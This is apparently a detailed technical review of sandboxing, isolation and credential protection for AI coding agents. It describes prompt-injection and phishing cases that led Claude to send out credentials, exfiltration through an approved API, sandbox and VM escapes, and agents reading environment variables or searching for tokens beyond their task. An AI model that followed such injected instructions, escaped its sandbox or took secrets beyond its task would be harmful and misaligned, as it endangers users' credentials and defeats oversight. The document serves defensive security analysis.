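Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. People may review each prompt more carefully when there are fewer of them, although Anthropic didn't test that.

The figure measures only interruptions. Anthropic calls the reduction safe, but its launch post gives no count of harmful commands that the sandbox stopped or missed. Anthropic's engineers also know the product unusually well, so companies less familiar with their tools may see a smaller drop.

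The main practical objection is that somebody has to set the limits before anyone knows what the agent will need, and each new kind of task may need different limits. This problem comes up quickly with the failing test, because many test suites use a database, which developers often run in Docker, a popular container program. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most database drivers can't connect from inside it because they don't use the proxy. Some common command-line tools for cloud services can also fail in the sandbox on a Mac.

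Where possible, Anthropic offers narrow fixes, such as allowing one more folder or host. For Docker, the fix is to exempt certain commands from the sandbox, so they run with the developer's full access. A developer in a hurry might exempt every Docker command. Even a narrow exemption can be risky if it covers a script in the project folder, because the agent can edit the script before running it.

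OpenAI partly addresses this with named permission profiles, which were in beta in July 2026. Each profile combines file and network rules. For example, a profile might let Codex edit a project and contact three approved hosts, but hide the project's secrets files from it. A company can write profiles once for its common tasks, but somebody still has to predict what each task needs and choose the right profile.

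### Limits that follow the task

Two research systems try to adjust the limits while the agent works. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) starts from the fact that the safe policy can change halfway through a task. Installing a project's dependencies requires the network, but running its tests afterwards may not. A fixed policy covering both steps has to leave the network open during the tests.

Sandlock, released in May for Linux, splits the work between the kernel and a supervising program. Landlock and seccomp enforce fixed rules, such as which folders a command may write to. When a decision depends on what is happening at the time, seccomp pauses the system call and passes it to the supervisor, which can allow it, refuse it or perform it on the command's behalf. A company can add its own code to the supervisor, for example to cut off the network once the test runner starts.

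Sandlock can also divide a job into stages with different rights. One stage could read private data without network access, while another uses the network but receives only what the first passes on. File changes can go to a temporary copy, so the developer can inspect them before keeping or discarding them.

Sandlock added only about 5 milliseconds to a command's start, and the test command finished about 44 times faster than in Docker. Python, Node and the test tool pytest ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders.

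The evidence on security is thinner. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a forbidden file or connecting to an unapproved host, and Sandlock handled all ten as its policy required. None of the checks involved a coding agent or an attacker trying to escape the sandbox. Somebody also still has to write the code that recognises when a task moves from one step to the next. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, which publishes Sandlock.

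In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) instead have a language model make these decisions. Their November system also pauses system calls before the kernel executes them. The model, which they call the arbiter, receives the developer's task, the agent's tool call and the agent's stated reason for it. It then judges whether the requested access is safe and whether the task needs it. The less necessary the access looks, the more confident the arbiter must be that it is safe.

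For example, the arbiter should let an agent edit the terminal's startup script if the developer asked to change the command search path, which is set there, but not if the task is to update a README file. A refusal blocks only that system call, so the rest of the command can often continue.

A coding task produced about 28,000 system call decisions on average, and sending them all to a model would have taken about 25 hours and cost $13. AgentBouncer therefore has 60 built-in rules for routine access and reuses the model's earlier answers within the same task, so it consulted the model only about eight times per task. It still added 47 seconds to tasks that otherwise took about a minute, and the model fees were less than half a cent per task.

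Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer with 340 attacks on an agent that was fixing real software bugs. The attacks came through instructions in the task, a malicious tool, a script already on the machine, or project code that did harm when the agent ran the tests. AgentBouncer reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 99.4% with no defence to 10.6%, and from 100% to 7.1% for those hidden in project code.

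When nobody attacked it, the agent fixed about as many bugs with AgentBouncer (72.9%) as without it (71.5%). One rival defence, which had a model check each tool call, allowed nearly as few attacks but blocked so much ordinary work that the agent fixed only 1.2% of the bugs.

Most of the successful attacks were steps that look harmless on their own, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere. Others wrote malicious code to the terminal's startup script, which the arbiter sometimes allowed because it had access to the file's name but not the new contents. Attacks that placed instructions in the task succeeded about twice as often as the rest (14.1% against 7.1%), because the arbiter also reads the task. The researchers used the same attacks against every defence, so they didn't measure how well AgentBouncer would resist an attacker who had studied the arbiter and tried to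 mislead it.

Joos and Pradel also tried the 60 built-in rules without the arbiter, refusing anything the rules did not allow. No attack succeeded, but the agent fixed only 8.2% of the bugs. They take this as evidence against fixed policies, but it is weak evidence against the sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code, because those allow writes to the project folder and the rules blocked them.

The study didn't compare AgentBouncer with either product's sandbox. Codex's default limits would probably have stopped many of the same attacks without using a model, including those that changed system files or sent data out. AgentBouncer's advantage should be greatest for tasks that need wider access than those defaults allow, but this hasn't been tested.

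## Where the first boundaries failed, and stronger isolation (mid-2025 to 2026)

Joos and Pradel attacked AgentBouncer in an experiment they designed. Products in daily use also fail in ways their makers did not think to test. In May 2026, Anthropic described several such failures in Claude Code and Claude Cowork. Three of them did not require breaking the operating system's sandbox or the virtual machine around the agent, because the design had left another route open.

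### Settings that ran before the developer agreed

When a developer opens an unfamiliar folder, Claude Code asks whether they trust it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, according to Anthropic, people reported three flaws that let code run before the developer had answered. In the simplest case, an attacker could put a hook in a repository's settings file, and a developer might then download the repository to review a proposed change. Claude Code read the settings file as it started, so the hook ran before the trust question appeared. In the other two cases, Claude Code also processed something from the folder too early.

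Permission prompts and the command sandbox did not protect against this attack, because hooks trigger no prompt and run outside the sandbox. The attack did not involve the model.

Claude Code now processes a project's settings only after the developer accepts the folder. Anthropic advises other companies to treat opening a project like a request from the internet. The fix still depends on the developer's decision, and someone who has just downloaded a repository to work on it will probably accept.

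### A phishing email with a prompt attached

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested whether an attack could come through a colleague. The researcher emailed an employee a prompt that read like ordinary setup instructions, but one step told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. The employee ran the prompt in Claude Code, as the email asked. Over 25 repeats of the prompt, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

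The 24 out of 25 result measures how reliably one well-made prompt worked, not how often such emails succeed. It still contrasts sharply with Anthropic's figures for prompt injection. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5% to 6% of cases after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. The model's defences look for instructions that conflict with what the user wants, but in the phishing exercise the instructions came from the user.

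NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* calls indirect prompt injection, delivered through repositories and other content, the primary threat to coding agents. A company that defends only against that remains open to an easier attack. Anthropic says a human contractor would have followed the same script, but that seems generous, since a careful one might ask why the setup involved sending keys to an unknown server.

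Anthropic's remedy is to restrict the agent's environment. Network limits can block the upload regardless of who requested it, and file limits can stop the agent from reading the cloud keys. Claude Code's sandbox can do both, but customers had to turn it on and hide the credential files themselves.

After the exercise, staff posted the working prompt in Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff then added a distinctive marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

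### Data sent to an approved address

The third failure affected Cowork, whose commands ran in a virtual machine that could contact only approved hosts, including Anthropic's own API, which Cowork needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated". The proxy had allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

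The leak became public soon after Cowork's release. On 16 January, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) described it as an existing, unfixed bug that also affected the new product. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was updating the virtual machine.

Anthropic used to think of its allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now describes each entry as a grant of capability, because approving a domain gives the agent access to every function available there. For example, approving Anthropic's API so that Claude could answer questions also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account.

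The same reasoning applies to github.com and most other useful domains on a coding agent's allowlist. Before approving a domain, a security team needs to ask what a stranger with their own account could do there.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts traffic to its API. The proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own token, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the agent. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program.

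This closes the hole for one domain, which Anthropic could do because it runs the service and issues the tokens. For a domain someone else runs, even a decrypting proxy needs a way to tell the company's account from an attacker's, and many services may not offer one.

### What a container adds

Other vendors' boundaries also failed through things they had deliberately allowed. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways past the limits of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run or load. The vendors fixed five of the seven, and Google downgraded the two reports on Antigravity because it judged the flaws hard to exploit. The researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for developers' machines, but the vendors'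 fixes support their findings.

A command sandbox is exposed to this because the agent works among the developer's own programs and files. Stronger isolation moves the agent to an environment where it can reach less.

A container gives programs their own set of files, their own list of running processes and, usually, their own network. Unlike Bubblewrap, which restricts access to the developer's existing disk, a container starts from a prepared image with its own copy of the tools, and the developer chooses which folders from the laptop to add, or "mount". If Claude Code fixes the failing test inside a container, the tests can read the project and the container's own files, but the keys in the developer's home folder aren't there unless someone mounted them.

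The whole agent can run inside a development container, including its file tools, hooks and local MCP servers, which a command sandbox doesn't cover. Anthropic publishes an example container with a firewall that blocks every destination the team hasn't approved, and considers such a setup suitable for unattended work. However, Claude Code doesn't require the container, so a developer can still start the agent directly on a laptop.

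Programs in a container share the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let a program out. Badly configured containers may be a more common cause of escapes. Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), a sponsored article by a researcher at the security company Escape, reports that agents escaped from misconfigured containers but never from hardened ones, whether those used runc, a standard program for starting containers, or gVisor.

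### gVisor and virtual machines

gVisor puts another program between the container and the host's kernel. According to Docker, whose main product is container software, this program intercepts every system call and handles it with its own versions of Linux's file, network and memory functions. When it does need the host's kernel, for example to read from the disk, it sends a much more restricted request.

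A malicious program therefore has far less of the host's kernel to attack, but gVisor's own code becomes critical to security, as Pillar Security points out. Anthropic uses gVisor for code that Claude runs in claude.ai, its chat product. Those containers run on Anthropic's servers and lose their files when the session ends, so they can do little damage, but Claude also can't use them to work on a project on the user's laptop.

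A virtual machine provides stronger isolation by running a complete operating system, including its own kernel, on simulated hardware. The hypervisor, the software that creates this hardware, keeps the virtual machine separate from the host. A program that takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor or find a connection left open. Anthropic calls this the strongest separation and recommends it to companies whose policies require the agent and the host to have separate kernels.

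Coding agents often run in microVMs, which are cut-down virtual machines that start quickly. *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers*, by Sekaran and Selajev, explains that Docker Sandboxes, a product for running agents, gives each agent a microVM with a private copy of Docker. If the failing test needs a database in Docker, the agent can start one inside the microVM without any access to the laptop's own Docker, which isn't possible in Claude Code's command sandbox.

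A cloud session runs the virtual machine on someone else's computer. In Anthropic's version, a network proxy applies a default allowlist, and the developer's GitHub token stays outside the virtual machine. Companies can also provide the infrastructure themselves, but then they are responsible for the isolation and network rules. Docker sells a similar service. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) describes it as microVMs that developers control with the same commands as local ones.

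The table compares these options. Its two start-up times come from Pillar Security and are for hosted services, Daytona for containers and E2B for microVMs.

| | Start-up cost | What stays exposed | Who must supervise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command sandbox | Very low | Most files for reading, the project for writing, and tools that run outside the sandbox | The developer, who must understand shell commands |
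| Container | About 90 milliseconds | Mounted folders, approved hosts and the host's kernel | Whoever sets the mounts and network rules |
| gVisor container | Similar to a container | Mounted folders, approved hosts and gVisor's own code | Whoever sets the mounts and network rules |
| Virtual machine | About 150 milliseconds for a microVM, longer for a full one | Shared folders, approved hosts and the hypervisor | Whoever sets the shared folders and network rules |
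| Cloud session | A remote machine must start, but the laptop does no work | The repository, approved hosts and the provider's systems | The provider, and whoever sets the network rules |

A difference of 60 milliseconds is trivial for an agent that works for several minutes, so start-up time is a poor reason to choose a container over a microVM. Memory, disk space and battery life matter more on a laptop.

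The last column reflects Anthropic's advice to match the isolation to what the user can judge. With a fixed boundary, most of the supervision happens when somebody sets it up rather than when each command runs. Setting it up carefully once is easier than reading a hundred prompts a day, but an error in the setup affects every session.

None of these options protects what the company deliberately shares with the agent. The agent may still be able to send readable files to an approved host or damage the code in a writable project. A virtual machine with a shared project folder is also open to some of the attacks that Cohen and colleagues found.

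### Why Cowork's agent left its virtual machine

Cowork runs Claude Code underneath, and its history shows the drawbacks of strong isolation. The first version ran the whole agent in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel on the user's computer. According to Anthropic, the virtual machine could access only Claude's configuration folder and the folder the user had chosen. The user's credentials stayed outside it.

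Cowork's first version had an advantage over Claude Code because it had no program that could exempt the agent's commands from the sandbox. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox controls whether each command runs inside it, and a tired user's click or a persuasive injected prompt can lead that program to make an exception.

But when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether, and Claude couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine but kept running commands inside it. If the virtual machine crashed, Claude could now explain the error and suggest a fix.

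Anthropic says the change had minimal effect on security because the virtual machine still limited the files and network that the agent's code could use. That is plausible for the code, but Anthropic gives no test results. The change also gave up part of the first design's appeal, because a program that handles the model's requests ran on the user's computer again.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, so it no longer isolates them. Inside it, they were hard to audit and sometimes broke when the virtual machine was updated, and some needed to connect to databases or other programs on the computer. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which ones to permit.

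Willison (2026) later applied the same split to coding agents. The tools released in *External sandboxes for coding agents* keep Claude Code, Codex or Pi outside and run every command in a separate Linux sandbox, which can access only the folders and hosts that the developer allows. The three versions are prototypes, and two of them use virtual machines or Apple's container system.

Even with the loop outside, the virtual machine still used resources on users' computers. The GitHub user davidellett, in *[BUG] Claude Desktop spawns 1.8 GB Hyper-V VM on every launch*, complained that it started even for people who only wanted to chat. Isolation also prevented companies' security software from monitoring the agent's activity inside the virtual machine.

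By October 2026, Anthropic had a version of Cowork that ran the virtual machine in the cloud. Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic said users had disliked that the local virtual machine took up disk space, drained the battery and hurt performance, and that work stopped when they closed the laptop (Willison, 2026, *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*). In the new version, each session has its own sandbox, and the desktop app fetches files from the user's computer when the session needs them.

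Rieseberg's reasons for the move were practical, but it also took the virtual machine off the user's computer. The desktop app now controls what the agent can reach on that computer, and it has to correctly allow or refuse each request for files.

### Did the standard components hold?

Anthropic concluded from its failures that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". It reported that the hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor had held, but its own allowlist proxy had failed. It said this was because skilled attackers had been testing the standard components for years, while few people had ever attacked the new code around them.

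Two later reports on Cowork fit this rule. In June 2026, Rapid7 (2026) listed a flaw in Cowork for Mac, which started the virtual machine without properly checking its disk image for changes. An attacker who could already run code on the Mac could use this flaw to take lasting control of the virtual machine. Users could fix it by upgrading.

The second report, SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026), concerned Windows. It describes how the security company Armadin got past the limits inside Cowork's virtual machine through a service that Cowork uses to control it. Armadin gained full administrator rights there and switched off the network limits. Anthropic did not accept this as a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer.

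Anthropic has a point, since someone who can already run programs on the computer can usually do plenty of harm without Cowork. Armadin's attack also started from outside the virtual machine, so it doesn't show that a hijacked agent could escape from within. The attack didn't break the hypervisor, but it does show that the code controlling a boundary needs as much care as the boundary itself.

A third case is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's claim. In July, researchers at Accomplish AI got Cowork's agent out of its local virtual machine on a Mac. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, the agent could then read and write files across the computer, including SSH keys and cloud credentials, without a permission prompt. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed.

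The attack needed two weaknesses. The first was a flaw in the Linux kernel, with a severity score of nearly eight out of ten, which gave the agent administrator rights inside the virtual machine. The second was Cowork's file sharing, which made the Mac's whole disk available to the virtual machine's administrator account on the assumption that the agent would never gain those rights. In May, Anthropic had written that only the chosen folder and Claude's configuration folder on the computer were visible.

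The kernel, a standard component, did fail, and Anthropic's design determined how much that failure exposed. If Cowork had shared only the chosen folder, the kernel flaw would have given the agent control of the virtual machine but not access to the rest of the disk. Again, the agent did not break the hypervisor. It got out through a connection that Cowork had set up.

Anthropic closed the report without a direct fix, but a later version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* called this a partial mitigation, because people who ran Cowork locally still had to tighten its settings themselves.

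Anthropic's claim is therefore too broad. Hypervisors held in all of these cases, as did the hardened containers in Escape's tests, but the Linux kernel, which is also a standard component, did not. A company that builds its own environment for agents should use established isolation software, as Anthropic recommends. It also needs to keep the guest's kernel up to date and limit what it shares with the virtual machine, so that losing control of the machine would do limited harm.

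### Comparing the tools a company can install

By late 2026, companies could choose from many ready-made sandboxes. Kudelski Security's *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 23 November 2026) compares four of them: nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. They use different kinds of boundary, so a company's choice of sandbox also determines how much of its developers' machines the agent will share.

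nono is an open-source tool that works without a virtual machine. It uses Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on a Mac, and according to Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), its limits last for as long as the confined program runs. A newer feature gives each tool call its own, narrower permissions. Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox both use microVMs, so the agent gets a separate kernel.

NVIDIA's OpenShell combines Docker with Landlock and seccomp to sandbox coding agents. The company's *What is the best tool for sandboxing an AI coding agent* (2026) names OpenShell as the best, mainly because developers can set it up with two commands. Easy installation matters because developers may skip a tool that takes an afternoon to configure, but it is not evidence of how well the sandbox contains an agent.

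TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reports a test from September 2026 in which no sandbox blocked every attack. The sandboxes included nono, Claude Code's own and two that TNG had built. The testers gave an agent a fake project containing API keys, put more fake secrets elsewhere on the machine and told the agent to escape. They turned off permission prompts so that only the sandbox could stop it. The six types of attack included reading the keys, writing outside the project and sending data out.

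Claude Code's sandbox protected well against writes outside the project, but the agent read the project's keys and sent them to an outside server. The test used bypass mode, where the network limit holds only if someone has locked the allowlist, so this result depends on the configuration. On Linux, nono couldn't hide a single file inside a folder the agent was allowed to use, and its network limits needed careful setup.

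TNG's own tools protected the keys better. One wraps the whole agent and prompts the user about each new file or host, which brings back some of the interruptions that sandboxes were supposed to remove. The other is a container that replaces the file of keys with an empty one and sends traffic through a proxy. The agent had administrator rights inside that container and deleted the container's entire file system, but the host was unharmed.

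TNG built two of the four tools it tested and doesn't say how many times it ran each attack, so its results are a weak basis for ranking products. They do show how much depends on configuration, even when the underlying technology is sound. TNG concludes that any of the four is better than no sandbox.

The keys in the test were in the project folder, which a coding agent has to read to do its work. Stronger isolation around the agent does not protect a key that is already inside. Help Net Security wrote in its article on nono that an agent with too many permissions "still holds every key it was handed", even in a container or microVM.

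## Keeping API keys out of the agent's reach (from October 2025)

An agent can't leak a key it never receives. In October 2025, Anthropic applied this idea in Claude Code on the web with a credential proxy, a service outside the sandbox that adds the real credential to permitted requests. A year later, a count of leaked passwords showed how easily keys still leaked when agents handled them.

### Passwords saved along with an approval

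KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026) describes how a password can leak through Claude Code's saved permissions. A developer asks Claude Code to check something in a staging database. The agent proposes a command that includes the database password, and the developer clicks "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then saves an allow rule containing the password in `.claude/settings.local.json`. If that file gets into a public repository, anyone can read the password.

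The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories for this file in early November 2026. According to Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), Apiiro found 104,185 copies, of which 1,122 (about 1.1%) contained at least one secret. Those copies contained 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords, 43 logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud.

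Headlines used a larger total of 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories (Smith, 2026, *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*). InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) explains that the other 1,160 came from older versions of the local file, settings files that teams share on purpose, and saved transcripts of agent sessions. The older versions account for 734 of these, so about 83% of the total came from current or past copies of that one file. However, not every secret came from a saved approval.

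Apiiro counted a value as a secret if it matched a provider's key format or appeared next to the address of a public server. It did not test the secrets, so nobody knows how many still worked, though one company it notified confirmed that its key had been live. Apiiro sells security products, so it benefits from a high count, but its definition leaves out passwords for servers on private networks.

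IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) reports that half of the files with leaked secrets had been public for at least 217 days, and that 211 forks (copies of a repository under other accounts) contained the same secrets. Deleting the file from the original repository doesn't remove it from the forks or from the project's history. Apiiro therefore advises developers to first replace every key the file has ever held, and then clean up.

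Risk also grew with use, because each click on "don't ask again" saves another command to the file. About one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes held a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes.

Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the file should stay on the developer's computer. When Claude Code creates the file, it tells Git to ignore it, so Cherny believed people had created and committed the exposed copies by hand.

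That protection applies only on the developer's computer, because Claude Code adds the file to an ignore list there and not to the project's own list. It also doesn't cover a file that is already in the repository. In that case, according to KIberblick, each new approval goes into the tracked file without the developer being told.

Apiiro also traced 1,105 of the repositories and found that in 539 of them, a commit listing Claude as co-author had changed the file. This makes it hard to accept that Cherny's explanation covers every case. It doesn't prove that Claude chose to include the file, since a developer may have asked the agent to commit everything. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro compared, only Claude Code saved the full approved command in a project file by default.

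A user had reported the problem to Anthropic in August 2025, and a bot closed the report in January 2026 because nobody had replied. After Apiiro's findings came out, Cherny said the team was considering a basic scan for secrets and better handling in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions, but he gave no date for a fix. TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) reports that when another commenter pointed out that auto mode can still save sensitive commands, Cherny called it a "good catch".

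A basic scan would miss many of these secrets. Apiiro ran two popular scanners on the 1,122 files. One flagged 564 and the other 643, and both missed the same 215. Scanners look for the distinctive formats of known keys, but a database password in a command can look like any other word.

Developers can avoid the leak by putting the name of an environment variable in the command instead of the password, so that the rule saved in the settings file contains only the name. The agent can still get the password, because any command it runs can read the variable. KIberblick also suggests approving a pattern instead of a single command, which keeps the password out of the rule but lets more commands run without a prompt.

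A private repository doesn't fully protect the file either. In April 2026, TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* reported that the security company Lakera had scanned about 46,500 packages, which are software that developers publish for others to install. The settings file was in 428 of them, and 33 copies held live credentials. Lakera's *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys* explains that publishing a package can include the file because it sits inside the project folder.

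### Keys that the agent finds by itself

Agents also come across keys while looking for something else. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all of the computer's environment variables instead and exposed live passwords. The assistant's own admission is weak evidence, since a model can misreport its earlier actions, but the behaviour resembles a case in Anthropic's incident log, in which an agent searched for other tokens after a login error.

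An agent can expose a key just by reading it. The key goes to the model provider with the rest of the prompt, and may also stay in a saved transcript, which is one of the places where Apiiro found secrets.

GitGuardian's *AI Agents Security for Developers* gives the example of a powerful token that a developer left in a configuration file six months earlier. A person would probably recognise that the token is unrelated to the task, but an agent trying to fix a problem "may simply use it".

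Such leftovers are common on build machines as well as laptops. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, studied 6,943 machines infected in Shai-Hulud 2, an attack on software packages. These machines, 59% of which were build machines, held 33,185 different secrets. A coding agent on the same machines could have reached many of them, though the attackers didn't need one to find them.

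In another attack, s1ngularity, a malicious package looked for a coding agent already installed on the victim's computer and had it search for credentials, according to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*.

Some secrets leak through the code itself. Endor Labs' *Secrets in AI Generated Code* cites GitGuardian's finding that 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code leaked a secret, against a baseline of 1.5%. The comparison doesn't show that the agent caused the difference, because people who use Claude Code may work on newer projects or make larger commits, either of which could raise the rate.

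*「秘密は隠しきれない」AI開発環境の危うさ* (ぱふぅ家のホームページ, 2026) summarises a study by researchers at York University and the University of Calgary of 446 Reddit posts about security and privacy problems with AI coding tools. Some developers complained that a tool had read secrets they thought they had hidden. The researchers attributed many of the problems to the tools' design rather than the language models. If they are right, a better model won't fix all of these problems, and it makes sense to change where the tools keep keys.

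### How the credential proxy handles a push

To fix a failing test in a cloud session of Claude Code on the web, the agent needs to download the project from GitHub and push its changes back. This would normally require a GitHub token inside the sandbox, where any command could read it.

Anthropic instead gives the sandbox a custom credential with limited access. All Git traffic goes to a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the credential and the request before adding the real GitHub token and forwarding the request. The same design keeps signing keys, which developers use to prove who made a change, out of the sandbox.

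Suppose the project is in a repository called `shop`, and the session may push only to a branch (a separate line of changes) called `fix-test`. Once the tests pass, the agent pushes its changes in the usual way. Git sends them to the proxy along with the limited credential. The proxy checks that the credential is valid and that the repository and branch match the session. It then attaches the GitHub token, and GitHub accepts the push. The token never appears in the agent's files or in the text the model reads.

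Now suppose hidden instructions in a file persuade the agent to push to `main`, the branch from which the company deploys its software. The agent's credential is still valid, but the push is to the wrong branch, so the proxy refuses the request without attaching the GitHub token. The agent can't find that token by searching the sandbox, because it isn't there.

Unlike the network proxies in command sandboxes, the Git proxy can tell the company's repository from an attacker's, because it checks the repository as well as the host on every request.

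The proxy works only if the sandbox has no other route to GitHub, so a security team that builds one also has to block direct connections. If the agent could connect directly, hidden instructions could supply an attacker's own key, as they did in the Cowork leak.

The branch check also doesn't assess the quality of the code. An agent can push a harmful change to `fix-test`, and the proxy will forward it even if the push starts a pipeline job that has production credentials.

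A Git proxy doesn't help with other keys either. If the failing test needs a database password, somebody still has to provide it. The company could build another proxy for the database, but each new service needs its own checks. If a proxy just adds a key to every request to a certain host, the key is hidden from the agent, but the agent can still do everything the key allows.

Finally, the proxy is a valuable target because it handles real tokens for many sessions. It is also custom software, which Anthropic later called the weakest layer in its own products. Anthropic's launch post explains the design but gives no results from attacks on it.

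### Other places to keep the secret

Vendors also separate agents from keys in other ways, which differ mainly in what the agent can still do after it starts work.

Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents, a service for running agents on its servers, keeps credentials in a protected store called a vault. A customer saves the login for an outside tool there. When the agent calls the tool, a proxy fetches the login from the vault and makes the call. As with Git, the agent gets the result but not the login. This suits tools that offer a few defined actions, since the customer can decide which actions the agent gets.

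Anthropic used Cowork's revocable session token to close the leak to other people's accounts. The token also ensures that someone who copied it would get access to one session instead of the user's whole account.

In Codex cloud, the version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's servers, Codex removes secrets before the agent starts. A setup script runs first and can use them, for example to download an organisation's private packages. Ordinary environment variables stay available throughout the task, so the agent can read a key that a developer has saved as a variable instead of a secret.

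This approach needs no proxy, but the agent can't later do work that requires the key, such as querying a staging database. The setup script can also undo the protection by writing the key to a file, where the agent may find it.

On a laptop, a program can store its login in the operating system's keychain, an encrypted store for passwords, instead of an ordinary file. Claude Code does this on a Mac with the login to its model provider, and Codex offers it as a setting. The keychain protects the login well against somebody who copies files from the disk, but less well against a program running under the developer's account, which may be able to request the login as the developer's other programs can.

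The last option is to let the agent hold a real token that soon expires. The agent's software requests a new token for each task, limited to what that task needs. GitHub, for example, can issue an app a token that covers chosen repositories and expires after an hour. Such tokens work with ordinary tools and need no proxy, but anyone who copies one can use it until it expires.

| Design | Who holds the secret | For how long | How to revoke access |
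|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy in Claude Code on the web | The proxy's side, outside the sandbox | While the developer keeps GitHub connected | Disconnect Claude from GitHub |
| Vault in Managed Agents | Anthropic's vault | Until the customer replaces or removes it | Remove it from the vault or cancel it at the service |
| Cowork session token | The virtual machine holds the token, but not the user's own credentials | One session | Cancel the token |
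| Codex cloud secret | OpenAI, which passes it to the setup script | Stored until deleted, but available only during setup | Delete it and cancel it at the service |
| Keychain | The developer's operating system | Until it expires or someone deletes it | Log out or cancel it at the service |
| Short-lived token | The agent's environment | Minutes or hours | Wait for it to expire or cancel it sooner |

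A company can combine these approaches. For instance, a vault can issue short-lived tokens, so that even a token leaked from the proxy would soon expire.

### Gold's case for trusting the agent

Some engineers doubt that hiding keys is worth much effort. In *I trust my coding agents with production secrets now*, Gold (2026) describes giving Claude and Codex access to server keys, an email password and the key to a private network. Gold has run server infrastructure for decades and now builds AI infrastructure at Clor, whose vault stores these secrets.

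The agents request a secret by name when a command needs it, so its value normally stays out of the text the model reads. They can also read the value directly, but Gold says they rarely need to and tend to be careful with it. The secrets therefore stay hidden mostly because of how the model behaves.

Gold's main argument is productivity. An agent with production access can investigate an outage, read the logs, deploy a fix and check that it worked. Without that access, Gold has to do those steps himself. He compares the agent to an inexperienced colleague, who might install malware or fall for a phishing email but still gets the access the job requires.

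Gold also thinks the newest models are hard to trick, and says he would not have given older ones this much access. He limits the claim to agents working on his own trusted code. He says opening an unknown GitHub project with the same access would be "a **very bad idea**". He runs the agents in containers, mainly to keep their work separate and limit the damage from mistakes, and doesn't expect the containers to stop a hijacked agent.

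His argument is strongest for a skilled person working on their own systems, who gets the benefit and bears most of the loss. A company has to protect customers too, and it may have hundreds of developers with different habits. The comparison with a colleague is also limited because a company can run many copies of the same model at once. A prompt that fools one copy may fool them all, as the repeated runs in Anthropic's phishing exercise suggest.

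Trusted code is also hard to guarantee, because most projects install packages that other people wrote, and s1ngularity spread through such packages. An agent that investigates outages will also read logs, which may contain text from outsiders.

### Why hiding the key is not enough

The main objection to hidden keys is that an agent can misuse a key without seeing it. Gold himself points out that an agent that uses his hidden private server key to get administrator access to a production server "can still `rm -rf` the production system", meaning delete its files. The server would accept the command because the login is valid.

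The objection is right about damage during a session, but hiding a key stops anyone from copying it and using it months later, from another machine, for unrelated purposes. An agent that can only send requests through a proxy stops being a danger when the session ends or the company closes the proxy. A hidden key also can't end up in a saved approval or a transcript, which is how many of the secrets in Apiiro's count became public.

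Gold accepts that a proxy can limit access, make it easier to revoke, and record what happened. He argues that none of this helps if the agent still has full control of production. That is a good argument against a proxy that forwards every request, but a weaker one against reducing what the agent may do.

**Scope** determines how much harm a misused key can cause. An agent debugging an outage may only need to read logs. If its key can read logs but can't delete anything, a mistaken or malicious delete command fails even if the agent can see the key. The proxy for Claude Code on the web similarly limits Git access to one branch.

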